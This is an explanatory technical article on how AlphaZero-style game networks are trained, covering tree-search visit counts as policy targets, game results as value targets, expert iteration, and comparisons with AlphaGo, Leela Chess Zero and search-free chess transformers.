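# Training targets of AlphaZero-style networks: what is learned from search and what from game results

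## How an AlphaZero-style system plays and learns

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Most of the method came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only program that DeepMind had published earlier that year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method more fully.

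Game programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. AlphaZero keeps both parts, but a neural network replaces the handwritten evaluation and also suggests which moves to consider. Training uses the results of search to improve the network.

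### The network

The network takes a position s and computes two outputs, (p, v). The policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move. A value of +1 means a certain win, −1 means a certain loss, and a number near 0 means a draw or even chances.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version in detail. The network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand, and two more record repetitions. The remaining seven grids hold information such as castling rights and move counters. The program always turns the board to the point of view of the player to move, so one network can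 play both colours.

The next part of the network is the trunk, the layers that both outputs share (McGrath and colleagues call it the torso). It has 20 residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to the previous block's output. After every block, the network holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. Two small "heads" take the last block's output as their input. The policy head scores 73 ways of moving a piece from each square, 4,672 in total, and the program then sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. The value head computes a single number from the same input.

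The policy and value heads are shallow compared with the trunk they share. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy head had two layers and the value head had three, while the trunk had 39 or 79. The two outputs therefore share nearly all of their computation.

### One simulation of the search

Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with only the current position and grows by about one position per simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the visit count N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried the move; the search value Q(s,a), the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached; and p(a|s), the probability the network assigns to the move.

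A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

and repeats this at each new position until it steps outside the tree. N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term is large for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is large for moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move pile up. Early on, p decides almost everything. With enough visits Q takes over.

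A made-up case shows the balance. Suppose c = 2 and the search has made 16 visits from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | p | N | Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network gave A twice the probability. If it scores −0.70, B's average drops to 0.02 and its sum to about 0.43, so the simulation after that returns to A.

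When selection reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it (*expansion*) and runs the network on it once (*evaluation*). The program uses p as the probabilities for the moves from that position and v as its score. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search got this score by playing the game out to the end with quick, crude moves, but AlphaZero-style systems use only the value head. If the game is already over at the new position, the program scores it by the rules instead.

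The last step is *backing up*. The program retraces the path to the root, adds one to N for each move on it, and averages the new score into each Q, switching the sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. A move's Q is therefore the average of all the scores the search has found below it. Stockfish and similar engines instead compute a minimax score, the result of best play by both sides within the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while minimax carries the largest error up to the root.

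### From visit counts to a finished game

When the simulations are done, the program turns the visit counts at the root into the search policy:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the distribution favors the most-visited moves. At τ = 1, the counts 11, 4 and 1 from the table give probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. At τ = 0.5 they give 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and a temperature close to zero after that. The higher temperature early on was meant to make the games differ.

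Random noise at the root also adds variety. Before each search, the program replaces the network's move probabilities p at the root with (1 − ε)·p + ε·η, where ε is 0.25 and η is a random distribution over the moves, drawn anew for each search from a Dirichlet distribution. A move to which the network gives almost no probability can then get a few visits. If those visits turn out badly, its Q falls and the search stops choosing it.

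In a game of chess, the program searches from the starting position, stores the position with its π, and picks a move at random according to π. It then turns the board round and does the same for Black, using the same network. If White gives checkmate on move 60, the program has stored 119 positions. It labels each one with the game result z, which is +1 for the 60 positions where White was to move and −1 for the 59 where Black was. After a draw, z would be 0 for every position. Each position is now a training example (s, π, z).

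In the training runs of McGrath and colleagues, the program played 80 percent of games under a rule that it resigned once its value estimate gave it an expected score of 5 percent or less. It played the other 20 percent to the end. When the program resigns, z is based on its own estimate that the position was lost, which is a small exception to the rule that z is the result played out on the board.

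### What the loss penalises

Training draws batches of stored examples at random and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the actual one. If v is 0.1, the term is 0.81 if the player to move went on to win and 1.21 if that player lost. The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how badly p matches π and is smallest when the two are equal. In the example above, where π is 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 and p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.80, and a perfect match would lower it to 0.78. Its minimum is zero only when π puts all its probability on one move. The third term is weight decay, a mild penalty on large parameters that helps prevent overfitting. Its constant c, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is different from the c used in the search. Silver and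 colleagues gave the first two terms equal weight.

For each position, the policy head's target is π, the search's final distribution over moves, and the value head's target is z, a single game result. Both are stored as numbers before training. Training does not backpropagate through the search tree, and the stored example contains none of the lines the search explored.

The improved network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero first tested each new network in a 400-game match and adopted it only if it won more than 55 percent of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters. Its chess run took nine hours, 700,000 training steps and 44 million games. Every move in self-play needs a search, so generating the games took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, while training the network took 64 chips of a newer generation.

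### The raw policy and the searching agent

"AlphaZero" can mean two players of very different strength. The searching agent, which combines the network with tree search, plays the training games and is the player that beat Stockfish. The raw policy runs the network once and plays the move with the highest p, without searching.

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's strength with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The searching agent, with five seconds a move, reached 5,185. The raw policy, playing without search, reached 3,055. That is still strong play, a little below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015, but search added more than 2,000 points. Interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute internally, mostly examines the network without the search.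 When such a study reports planning inside the network, it means planning within a single pass from board to output, with no tree search.

### Expert iteration

The general name for this cycle is expert iteration, from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* by Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), who developed the idea independently of DeepMind. In their terms, the tree search is a slow, strong expert, and the network is a fast apprentice that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. They tested this on Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. A network trained on the moves of a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations a move roughly equalled that search without doing any search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they put the network inside the search, the combination beat the plain search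 in 97 percent of games. Repeating the cycle gives the network a stronger expert to imitate each time, as long as searching with the network still beats the network alone.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most interpretability work on such systems uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that volunteers began in 2018 to recreate AlphaZero. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, volunteers' computers download the latest network, play it against itself and upload the games, and central servers train new networks on them. The project also publishes its finished networks and checkpoints saved during training, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) notes, so anyone can study them. Leela has a built-in mode that chooses moves from the raw policy, without search.

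Leela Chess Zero now differs from AlphaZero in ways that affect its training. Its *Alphazero Primer* gives the same selection formula, but the value head now outputs separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, which the search converts to a single number (in the simplest version, win minus loss). A third head estimates how many moves remain. Part of the training pipeline checks positions against endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with few pieces, and corrects the training data where needed. By late 2024, most of the networks in use came from supervised training on data from earlier self-play runs, so a network may have learned from the searches of a different, older one.

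The trunk has changed most since AlphaZero. AlphaZero's convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1. Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture used in language models. They process the 64 squares as a language model processes words, and any square can use information from any other within one layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the raw policy of BT4, its strongest transformer at the time, was 270 Elo stronger than that of its best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a network from the same family, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, fine-tuned to use only the current position and not the preceding ones.

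That study concerns the policy output, which learns from π, but the layers it examines also feed the value head, which learns from z.

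## What counts as model-free pressure and what counts as imitation of search

AlphaZero's training target π comes from a search that tries out moves, most of which are never played in the game, while its other target, z, comes from the result of one game. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards such as winning, the terms for this difference usually describe whole algorithms.

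*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the environment. A program with a model can return to the same position repeatedly and try a different move each time, while a model-free program must continue from the position its last move led to. By this definition AlphaZero is model-based, since its search can take back any move. We learn little about the value head from this classification, because the game result z can be computed without taking back a move.

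The same survey separates targets that come out of planning from targets that come out of data collected in the real environment. Applied to one target at a time, this gives two definitions:

- A search target is the conclusion of a search run from the position itself. A network that matches it imitates the search.
- A model-free target comes only from what happened in played games, with no simulation of alternatives from the position.

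Model-free pressure is the direction in which training on a model-free target changes the network's parameters.

### Three questions to ask of a target

1. What computation produced it?
2. Who played the games it comes from? The players determine which positions turn up in training and, if the target is a result, what happened after each one.
3. What must the network compute to match it?

Of the two targets, only π requires a search of the position being labelled. If the players had flipped a coin to choose the move in this one position and then carried on as usual, the game would still have a result, so z would exist and mean the same thing. There would be no π, because the players would not have searched that position.

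The policy head and the value head can learn from different players. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, the raw network played the games that supplied positions during expert iteration, and a tree search then labeled those positions. The policy head therefore imitated a search that hadn't played the games. The value head learned from the results of the raw network's games, because playing the 100,000 or more games it needed with full search would have taken too much computation. AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation, which was enough for the searching agent to play the games. Both value heads had model-free targets, but AlphaGo Zero's learned to predict the results of games between much stronger players.

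### AlphaGo: training without search targets

The original AlphaGo is the clearest contrast with AlphaZero. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained separate policy and value networks in three stages, none of which used a search target.

The policy network first learned to predict human moves, from about 29 million positions in 160,000 games on an online Go server. Each update raised log p(a|s), where a is the move the human played. The network then played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, picking its moves from its own probabilities without search. The update after these games is called a policy gradient:

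change in parameters ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

ρ stands for the network's parameters and a for the move it played. The update is the one for imitating human moves multiplied by the factor z, so training makes the moves of won games more likely and the moves of lost games less likely.

The three-move example from the search shows how this differs from AlphaZero's policy target. The network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy network calculates a raw score for each move before converting the scores to probabilities, and one training example pushes those scores as follows:

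| Training example | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human played A | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| The network played A and won | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| The network played A and lost | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| A search visited the moves 11, 4 and 1 times | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The policy gradient is noisy. If A was a good move and the network lost because of a blunder 40 moves later, A still becomes less likely. Only an average over many games separates good moves from bad ones. The visit counts compare all three moves in one example, and the update they produce shrinks to zero as p approaches π. The policy gradient also provides information about a move only when the network plays it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that once a move's probability has dropped to zero, the network receives no more rewards from it, so no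 later update can raise that probability again.

In AlphaGo the method worked well from a good starting point, a policy trained to imitate human moves. After one day of training on 50 graphics processors, the refined policy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without search, it also won 85 percent of games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network was trained last, on 30 million positions, each from a separate game. In each game, the human-imitating policy played the opening, the program made one random legal move, and the refined policy played both sides to the end. The position after the random move was added to the training data, labelled with the game's result, z. Taking only one position per game prevented memorisation. A value network trained on whole human games had an error of 0.19 on its training data and 0.37 on new games,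 while the network trained on one position per game had errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

AlphaGo used tree search only to play matches with the finished networks. The human-imitating policy guided this search better than the refined one, although it was the weaker player on its own. The researchers attribute this to humans choosing a range of promising moves, while the policy gradient favours the single best one.

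AlphaGo's network received some search results as input. A ladder in Go is a chase that can run across the whole board, and its success may depend on a distant stone. AlphaGo's program worked out ladders with a small search and included the answer in the network's input, so the network was under little pressure to work them out itself. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones and the recent history, and Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late in training it mastered ladders.

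The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 trained its value network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played with search, whereas the earlier value network had learned from games played by the policy network. The target was still a model-free game result, but the network now had to predict the outcome of play between two searching agents. A searching agent may win a position that the raw policy would lose.

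### Learning from people and learning from an engine

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained one transformer design for two purposes. For Leela, the policy head learned the distribution of search visits from engine self-play. For Maia-3, a model of human play, it learned the moves people played in Lichess blitz games. The value head learned from game results in both cases.

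Human moves count as model-free targets under the definition, even though people look ahead, because the game record contains only the move and doesn't show how the player chose it or how far they looked. A network trained on these moves learns to imitate players, including their blunders. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings as input, since the most likely move in a position may be a mistake when a beginner is playing and the right move when a master is. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicted 57.1 percent of human moves in a standard test set. Improving on that would require modeling people better, which can mean playing worse chess.

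*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took its positions from human games but all its labels from search, and did not use the games' results. It extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 ran for 50 milliseconds on each position to estimate the winning chances of the player to move, and for another 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

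"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on three kinds of label: the value of a position, the value of a move, and Stockfish's best move. All three are search targets. A value output can therefore imitate search just as a policy output can, and the kind of target it learned from can't be identified from its form (one number per position). The largest network, trained on move values, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It scored 2299 in the paper's own tournament, where Stockfish scored 2711 at the time limit used for the labels.

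One of its weaknesses came from the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such outputs to a winning chance of 100 percent, so the target lost the difference that Stockfish's search had found between, for example, a mate in three and a mate in five. Their program sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, and they had to add a check with Stockfish for overwhelmingly won positions.

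### Borderline cases

In a one-step backup, the program tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting positions with the current value head, and uses the best result as the target for the original position. No model-free method can do this, because this requires taking moves back. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020), by the same group as the survey, puts value iteration, the classic algorithm built on such backups, in the same class as AlphaZero. A one-step backup is a search target by definition, although the search is only one move deep. Repeated backups can still carry information across many moves. A checkmate changes the value of the position one move earlier, the next round of training changes the value of the position before that, and so on.

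AlphaZero's search looks many moves ahead within a single round. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as policy improvement over several steps, whereas older methods choose the best move by looking one step ahead. The difference is of degree, so it helps to state a search target's depth as well as its type.

Bootstrapping without search looks similar to a one-step backup but counts as model-free pressure. The program plays one move, evaluates the position it reaches, and uses that value as the target for the position before, without trying the alternatives. Suppose three moves lead to positions worth 0.10, 0.20 and −0.30 to the player, and the policy plays them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Over many games the bootstrapped target averages 0.09, the value of the policy's own play, whereas the one-step backup gives 0.20, the value of the best move.

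Miłosz and colleagues used bootstrapping of this kind to retrain BT4, the Leela network, for play without search. They argue that Leela's usual training suits this purpose badly because visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who won't search, and because the training games come from the searching agent, which reaches different positions from the raw policy. In their method, the raw policy plays the games and learns by policy gradient, with a penalty that stops it from dropping moves the original BT4 rated highly. BT4 learned those ratings from visit counts, so the policy head is trained partly by model-free pressure and partly by indirect imitation of search.

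After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and the best version gained about 17 Elo. The gain may be small because BT4 had already learned, by imitating search, most of what this kind of training can teach. But 2,000 steps is also a short run, and the penalty limited how far the policy could move.

Sometimes the label is just the move that the search chose, as in an earlier system for Atari video games that Silver and colleagues mention. The network is still learning to imitate the search, from a label with less detail than π, even though a list of played moves looks like a plain game record. The coin test shows this, because if a coin chose the moves, the labels would be the coin's moves.

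The game result z remains a model-free target however often training reuses it. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games, and *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) notes that replaying stored experience can be indistinguishable from consulting an accurate model. But this equivalence holds only for moves that were actually played, because stored games don't include what would have followed a different move.

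| Target | What produced it | Who played | What the network must compute | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, refined policy | Game result, applied to the moves played | Raw policy | Which moves win for the raw policy | Model-free |
| AlphaGo 2015, value | Game result | Raw policy | Who wins if the raw policy plays on | Model-free |
| AlphaGo 2016 match version, value | Game result | Searching agent | Who wins if the searching agent plays on | Model-free |
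| Hex expert iteration, policy | Visit counts | Raw policy | Where the search puts its visits | Search |
| Maia-3, policy | A person's choice of move | People | What a player of a given rating does | Model-free, imitates players |
| Stockfish labels, value | 50 ms of Stockfish search | People | Stockfish's evaluation | Search |
| One-step backup, value | Value head, after every legal move | Any player | Value of the best move | Search, one move deep |
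| Bootstrapping from the played move, value | Value head, after one move | Raw policy | Value of the policy's own play | Model-free |
| AlphaZero, policy | Visit counts | Searching agent | Where the search puts its visits | Search |
| AlphaZero, value | Game result | Searching agent | Who wins if the searching agent plays on | Model-free |

### AlphaZero's two targets

As a first approximation, AlphaZero's policy head has a search target and its value head has a model-free target. The same is true of Leela when it trains on visit counts and game results.

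Anyone with the right network and settings can calculate a search target for a new position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this for chess puzzles, running Leela's self-play search on each one to find the policy target that training would have assigned. Getting the game result z, however, requires playing the game out, and a second game from the same position may end differently.

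The type of target doesn't determine how much look-ahead the network performs. If a player has just captured a queen and the only sensible reply is to recapture, the search will put nearly all its visits on that reply, and a network can match π by recognising a familiar pattern. If a quiet position contains a forced mate in four that the searching agent will find, a value head that predicts the win has to detect the mate somehow, even though its target is only a game result. Internal look-ahead can even arise without any search in training, as researchers have reported for model-free agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A network can also match a search's conclusions without reproducing its steps. For example, a 16-layer transformer is too small to repeat the thousands of evaluations behind one Stockfish label.

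### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

Both heads learn by fitting stored targets, which is ordinary supervised learning. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) makes this point and contrasts AlphaGo Zero with reinforcement learners, which optimise a reward function. AlphaGo Zero instead uses tree search to improve its policy, and training moves the policy towards one that the search no longer changes. On this view, "reinforcement learning pressure" is the wrong term for how either head is trained.

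He is right about a single training step. The loss on v has the same form whether z comes from self-play or from human games. It rewards accurate prediction, so a value head that correctly forecasts a defeat is not penalized for the defeat. AlphaZero's loss also has no term that multiplies log p by z, unlike AlphaGo's policy gradient. This is a good reason to prefer the term "model-free", which describes where a target comes from rather than the form of the loss.

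Over many rounds, though, game results do shape the policy head indirectly, through later searches. The result z trains the value estimate v, the search averages v into Q, Q influences which moves the search visits, and the visit counts become the next policy target π. Silver and colleagues describe this cycle as approximate policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

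### Is any target free of search?

The searching agent plays every training game, so search also affects z. Search determines which positions occur and chooses every move that follows them, and it can end the game through the resignation rule. Silver and colleagues say explicitly that the value head evaluates the "(much stronger) search policy", not the raw network policy.

All this concerns who played the games, and it changes what the value head learns. But z still doesn't contain the search's evaluation of the position it labels, which matters when that evaluation is wrong. Suppose the search rates a certain kind of position at +0.6, but the player to move wins 40 of 100 such games and loses 60. A value head trained on search values would move towards +0.6 and repeat the error. If trained on game results, it would move towards −0.2, and later searches that use it would rate such positions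 lower.

The correction works only if the players find the refutation during the game. If both sides overlook it every time, the results will match the faulty search's evaluation, and the network will learn the error from z.

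## The policy head: learning to match visit counts

The policy head's target π gives each legal move its share of the search's visits, which the search's selection rule determines. DeepMind's researchers designed this rule by hand, and the visit distribution it produces isn't obvious from its formula. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) derives that distribution, so it is now possible to calculate what the policy head learns from a given search.

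### What the visit counts approximate

Each visit to a move shrinks the exploration term in its selection score. The move with the largest score therefore loses some of its lead whenever the search picks it, and over many simulations the scores of all the moves draw level. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, derive the result from this observation. Write q(a) for the search value of move a at the root and y(a) for its share of the visits. The selection score is then roughly

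q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a)

where λ depends only on the exploration constant c, the number of simulations N and the number of legal moves |A|:

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

If every move has the same score, α, then

y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a))

and α is the one number above the largest q that makes the shares add up to 1. A move gets a large share if the network gave it a high probability, or if its search value is close to α.

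Grill and colleagues show that the same y solves an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to distribute probability over the moves, it is the one that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

The first term is the average search value of a move drawn from y. The second penalizes departures from the network's own probabilities, p. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)) over the moves. It is zero when y equals p and infinite if y gives zero probability to a move that has nonzero probability under p. The visit counts are thus a compromise between the search values q and the network's probabilities p, with λ setting the weight on p. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a longer search gives more weight to q.

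The match is approximate because visits come in whole numbers. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's share of the visits would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is about 0.035 for a chess position with 30 legal moves and 800 simulations. The denominator includes |A| because Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero. In a real search, the solution shifts as q changes, and the visits lag behind it.

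### A worked example

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves with network probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and search values q of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The third move has the highest search value but the lowest probability. With c = 1.5 and 100 simulations, and with q held fixed for simplicity, λ = 1.5 × 10/103 ≈ 0.146 and α ≈ 0.52, because 0.146 × (0.6/0.52 + 0.3/0.42 + 0.1/0.02) ≈ 1.

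| Move | Network's p | Search value q | Target π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | +0.63 |

These shares correspond to about 16, 10 and 74 visits. The average search value is 0.08 for a move drawn from p and 0.37 for a move drawn from π.

A gets a larger target than B even though the search gave B a higher value. The network's prior probability for A was twice that for B, and 100 simulations aren't enough to cancel that difference. The order of the moves below the top one in π therefore partly repeats the network's own prior.

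The target also depends on the length of the search. With 10 simulations the same p and q give a target of 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41, and with 800 they give 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. Inferior moves never disappear from the target completely. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one of which wins 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The search keeps returning to the worse machine, and the share of visits it spends there falls only as 1/√N. A move with 5 percent of the visits may therefore be one that the search had already rated as worse and was still revisiting, so the 5 percent doesn't mean that the move has a 5 percent chance of being best.

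### The push on the raw scores

The policy head turns its raw scores ℓ(a), or logits, into probabilities by p(a) = exp ℓ(a) / Σ_b exp ℓ(b). Because the target's probabilities add up to 1, the policy term of the loss becomes

−Σ_a π(a) log p(a) = −Σ_a π(a) ℓ(a) + log Σ_b exp ℓ(b)

The derivative of the loss with respect to ℓ(a) is p(a) − π(a). Training moves the scores against the derivative, so each move's score changes in proportion to π(a) − p(a), the network's error on that move, shown in the last column of the table. Training on this one example lowers the scores of A and B and raises the score of C.

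In the same position, a policy gradient, the method that refined the original AlphaGo's policy, would instead adjust the policy according to the game's result. The raw policy would usually play A, and if it went on to win, training would push A up and C down, both in the wrong direction. It would play C once in ten games, and the push on C would then be +0.90 after a win and −0.90 after a loss.

If we ignore draws and assume that the average results after the three moves equal the search values, the push on C averages +0.04 over many games, with a standard deviation of 0.30 from game to game. It would take about 200 games from this position for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Self-play hardly ever returns to the same middlegame position 200 times, so a policy gradient has to pool evidence from similar positions.

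Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, describes a match of 100 games, each 300 moves long, between two equal players (*Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). One player wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move. Reinforcing the winner's play means training on thousands of moves to learn from that one, whereas search supplies a separate target for every move.

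### What the target leaves out

The vector π contains far less data than the search that produced it. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, the result of 10,000 simulations fitted in well under a kilobyte. C might have received its 74 visits because the search found a forced win, while a move in another position could receive 74 visits because the value head rated the board highly one move later. The two targets would be identical and would push the policy head in the same way. The training example contains no line of play to copy, so the head must learn its own way to detect the forced win in a single pass.

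The target π is also computed the same way whether the game was won or lost. If a player searches well for 60 moves and then loses through one oversight, the 60 good targets are still used for training. But the policy head also learns from the search's mistakes. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves on the policy only as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. Jang describes how this can fail. If the players always resign early, the training data no longer include finished positions, the value head becomes worse at evaluating them, and the search starts to shift visits away from good moves to which p already gave high probability. Training on these visit counts then makes the policy worse. Even a string of losses can correct it only indirectly, through the value head and later searches. Jang's remedy is to play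 about a tenth of the games to the end.

Visit-count targets penalize a good move most when the search never visits it. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small counterexample. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search runs only two simulations. AlphaZero's rule uses one on each of the first two moves. The visit-count target is then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so training lowers the probability of the only winning move from 0.2 toward 0. A move drawn from the raw policy is worth 0.2 on average before training, and would be worth 0 if the policy head matched the target perfectly. Nothing in the search suggested that the third move was bad, but the target doesn't distinguish a move that was never examined from one that was examined and rejected.

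### A moving target and its fixed point

Christiano, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes p as chasing a moving target, because the search it imitates improves whenever p does. If the head in the worked example learns 0.17, 0.10 and 0.73 exactly, and the search starts again from there with the same q, the next target is 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93, and the one after that is 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The push on C drops from +0.63 to +0.20 and then to +0.05. B takes four rounds to overtake A, and by then each has less than 1 percent.

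The policy p stops changing at a fixed point, where the search returns the p it was given. In the formula, y(a) = p(a) requires α − q(a) to equal λ for every move with nonzero probability, so p must either put all its probability on one move or divide it among moves with the same search value.

When moves are equally good, the search visits them in proportion to p, however p is divided among them. David Wu, who wrote the open-source Go program KataGo, suspects that this property is important. In a footnote to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), he reports that in informal tests, other selection formulas could disrupt training unless he corrected the target, even when they made the program stronger in matches. A rule that spread visits more evenly than p, for instance, would push the policy towards choosing uniformly among equally good moves in each round of training.

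The formula also allows a bad fixed point. If p gives the best move a probability of exactly zero, that move's target stays at zero. A network's probabilities never reach zero, but they can become so small that 800 simulations never include the move, which has the same effect. AlphaZero adds random noise at the root so that the search can still try such moves.

During actual training, q also changes, because it depends on the value head and on the policy at later positions in the tree. Anthony and colleagues tested the effect of the value estimates separately. They trained a Hex policy without a value network until they had about 550,000 positions, then added a value output and continued training, while a comparison run continued without one for the same time. The searches that used value estimates were clearly stronger, and the raw policies trained to imitate them soon became stronger too.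 Later raw policies, playing without search, comfortably beat the full searches from earlier in training.

The fixed point is the policy that a particular search and value head can no longer improve, which isn't guaranteed to be perfect play. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) prove convergence to optimal play for a related target in finite problems, but only if every move starts with nonzero probability and the evaluation errors shrink to zero.

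### Two experiments on Hex

Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions, each labelled by a plain tree search. One learned to predict only the move that the search chose, which was the most-visited one, and the other learned the full distribution of visits. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger when both played their most probable move.

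Anthony and colleagues suggest that visit counts help because they show how much a mistake matters. If two moves are nearly as good as each other, their visits are close, and the loss for preferring the wrong one is small. The network can then accept errors where little depends on them and be more accurate in critical positions. A label that names only the chosen move penalises both kinds of error equally. The gap of 50 Elo is modest, equivalent to a score of about 57 percent, so training on the chosen moves alone already gave most of the benefit of imitating search. Visit counts also help in a way that this test didn't measure, because the next search uses the probabilities of all the moves, including those that the current search didn't choose.

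The other experiment compared expert iteration with a policy gradient. Both started from the same network, already trained to imitate a tree search, and neither used a value network. Expert iteration reached stronger raw policies for the same number of network evaluations and improved steadily in each of five runs. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the search protects against overfitting to the current opponent because it explores several replies to each move it recommends, whereas a policy gradient learns only from the replies that occurred.

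This is good evidence that search targets train a policy efficiently for a tactical board game, but the experiment used a small 9×9 board and a simple opponent. Its policy-gradient version also had no value network, whereas later policy-gradient methods use learned values to reduce the noise in their updates.

### Exploration noise in the target

The noise that AlphaZero adds at the root gets into the training data. The search uses the noisy probabilities in place of p, so the visit counts approximate the compromise between q and the noisy version. For example, suppose the network gives a poor chess move a probability of 0.001 in a position with 30 legal moves. If the noise, which has a weight of one quarter, is 0.4 for that move, its probability in the search rises to about 0.10. With 800 simulations, c = 1.5 and a search value 0.35 below α, the move gets about eleven visits, or 1.5 percent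 of the target, whereas it would have had none without noise.

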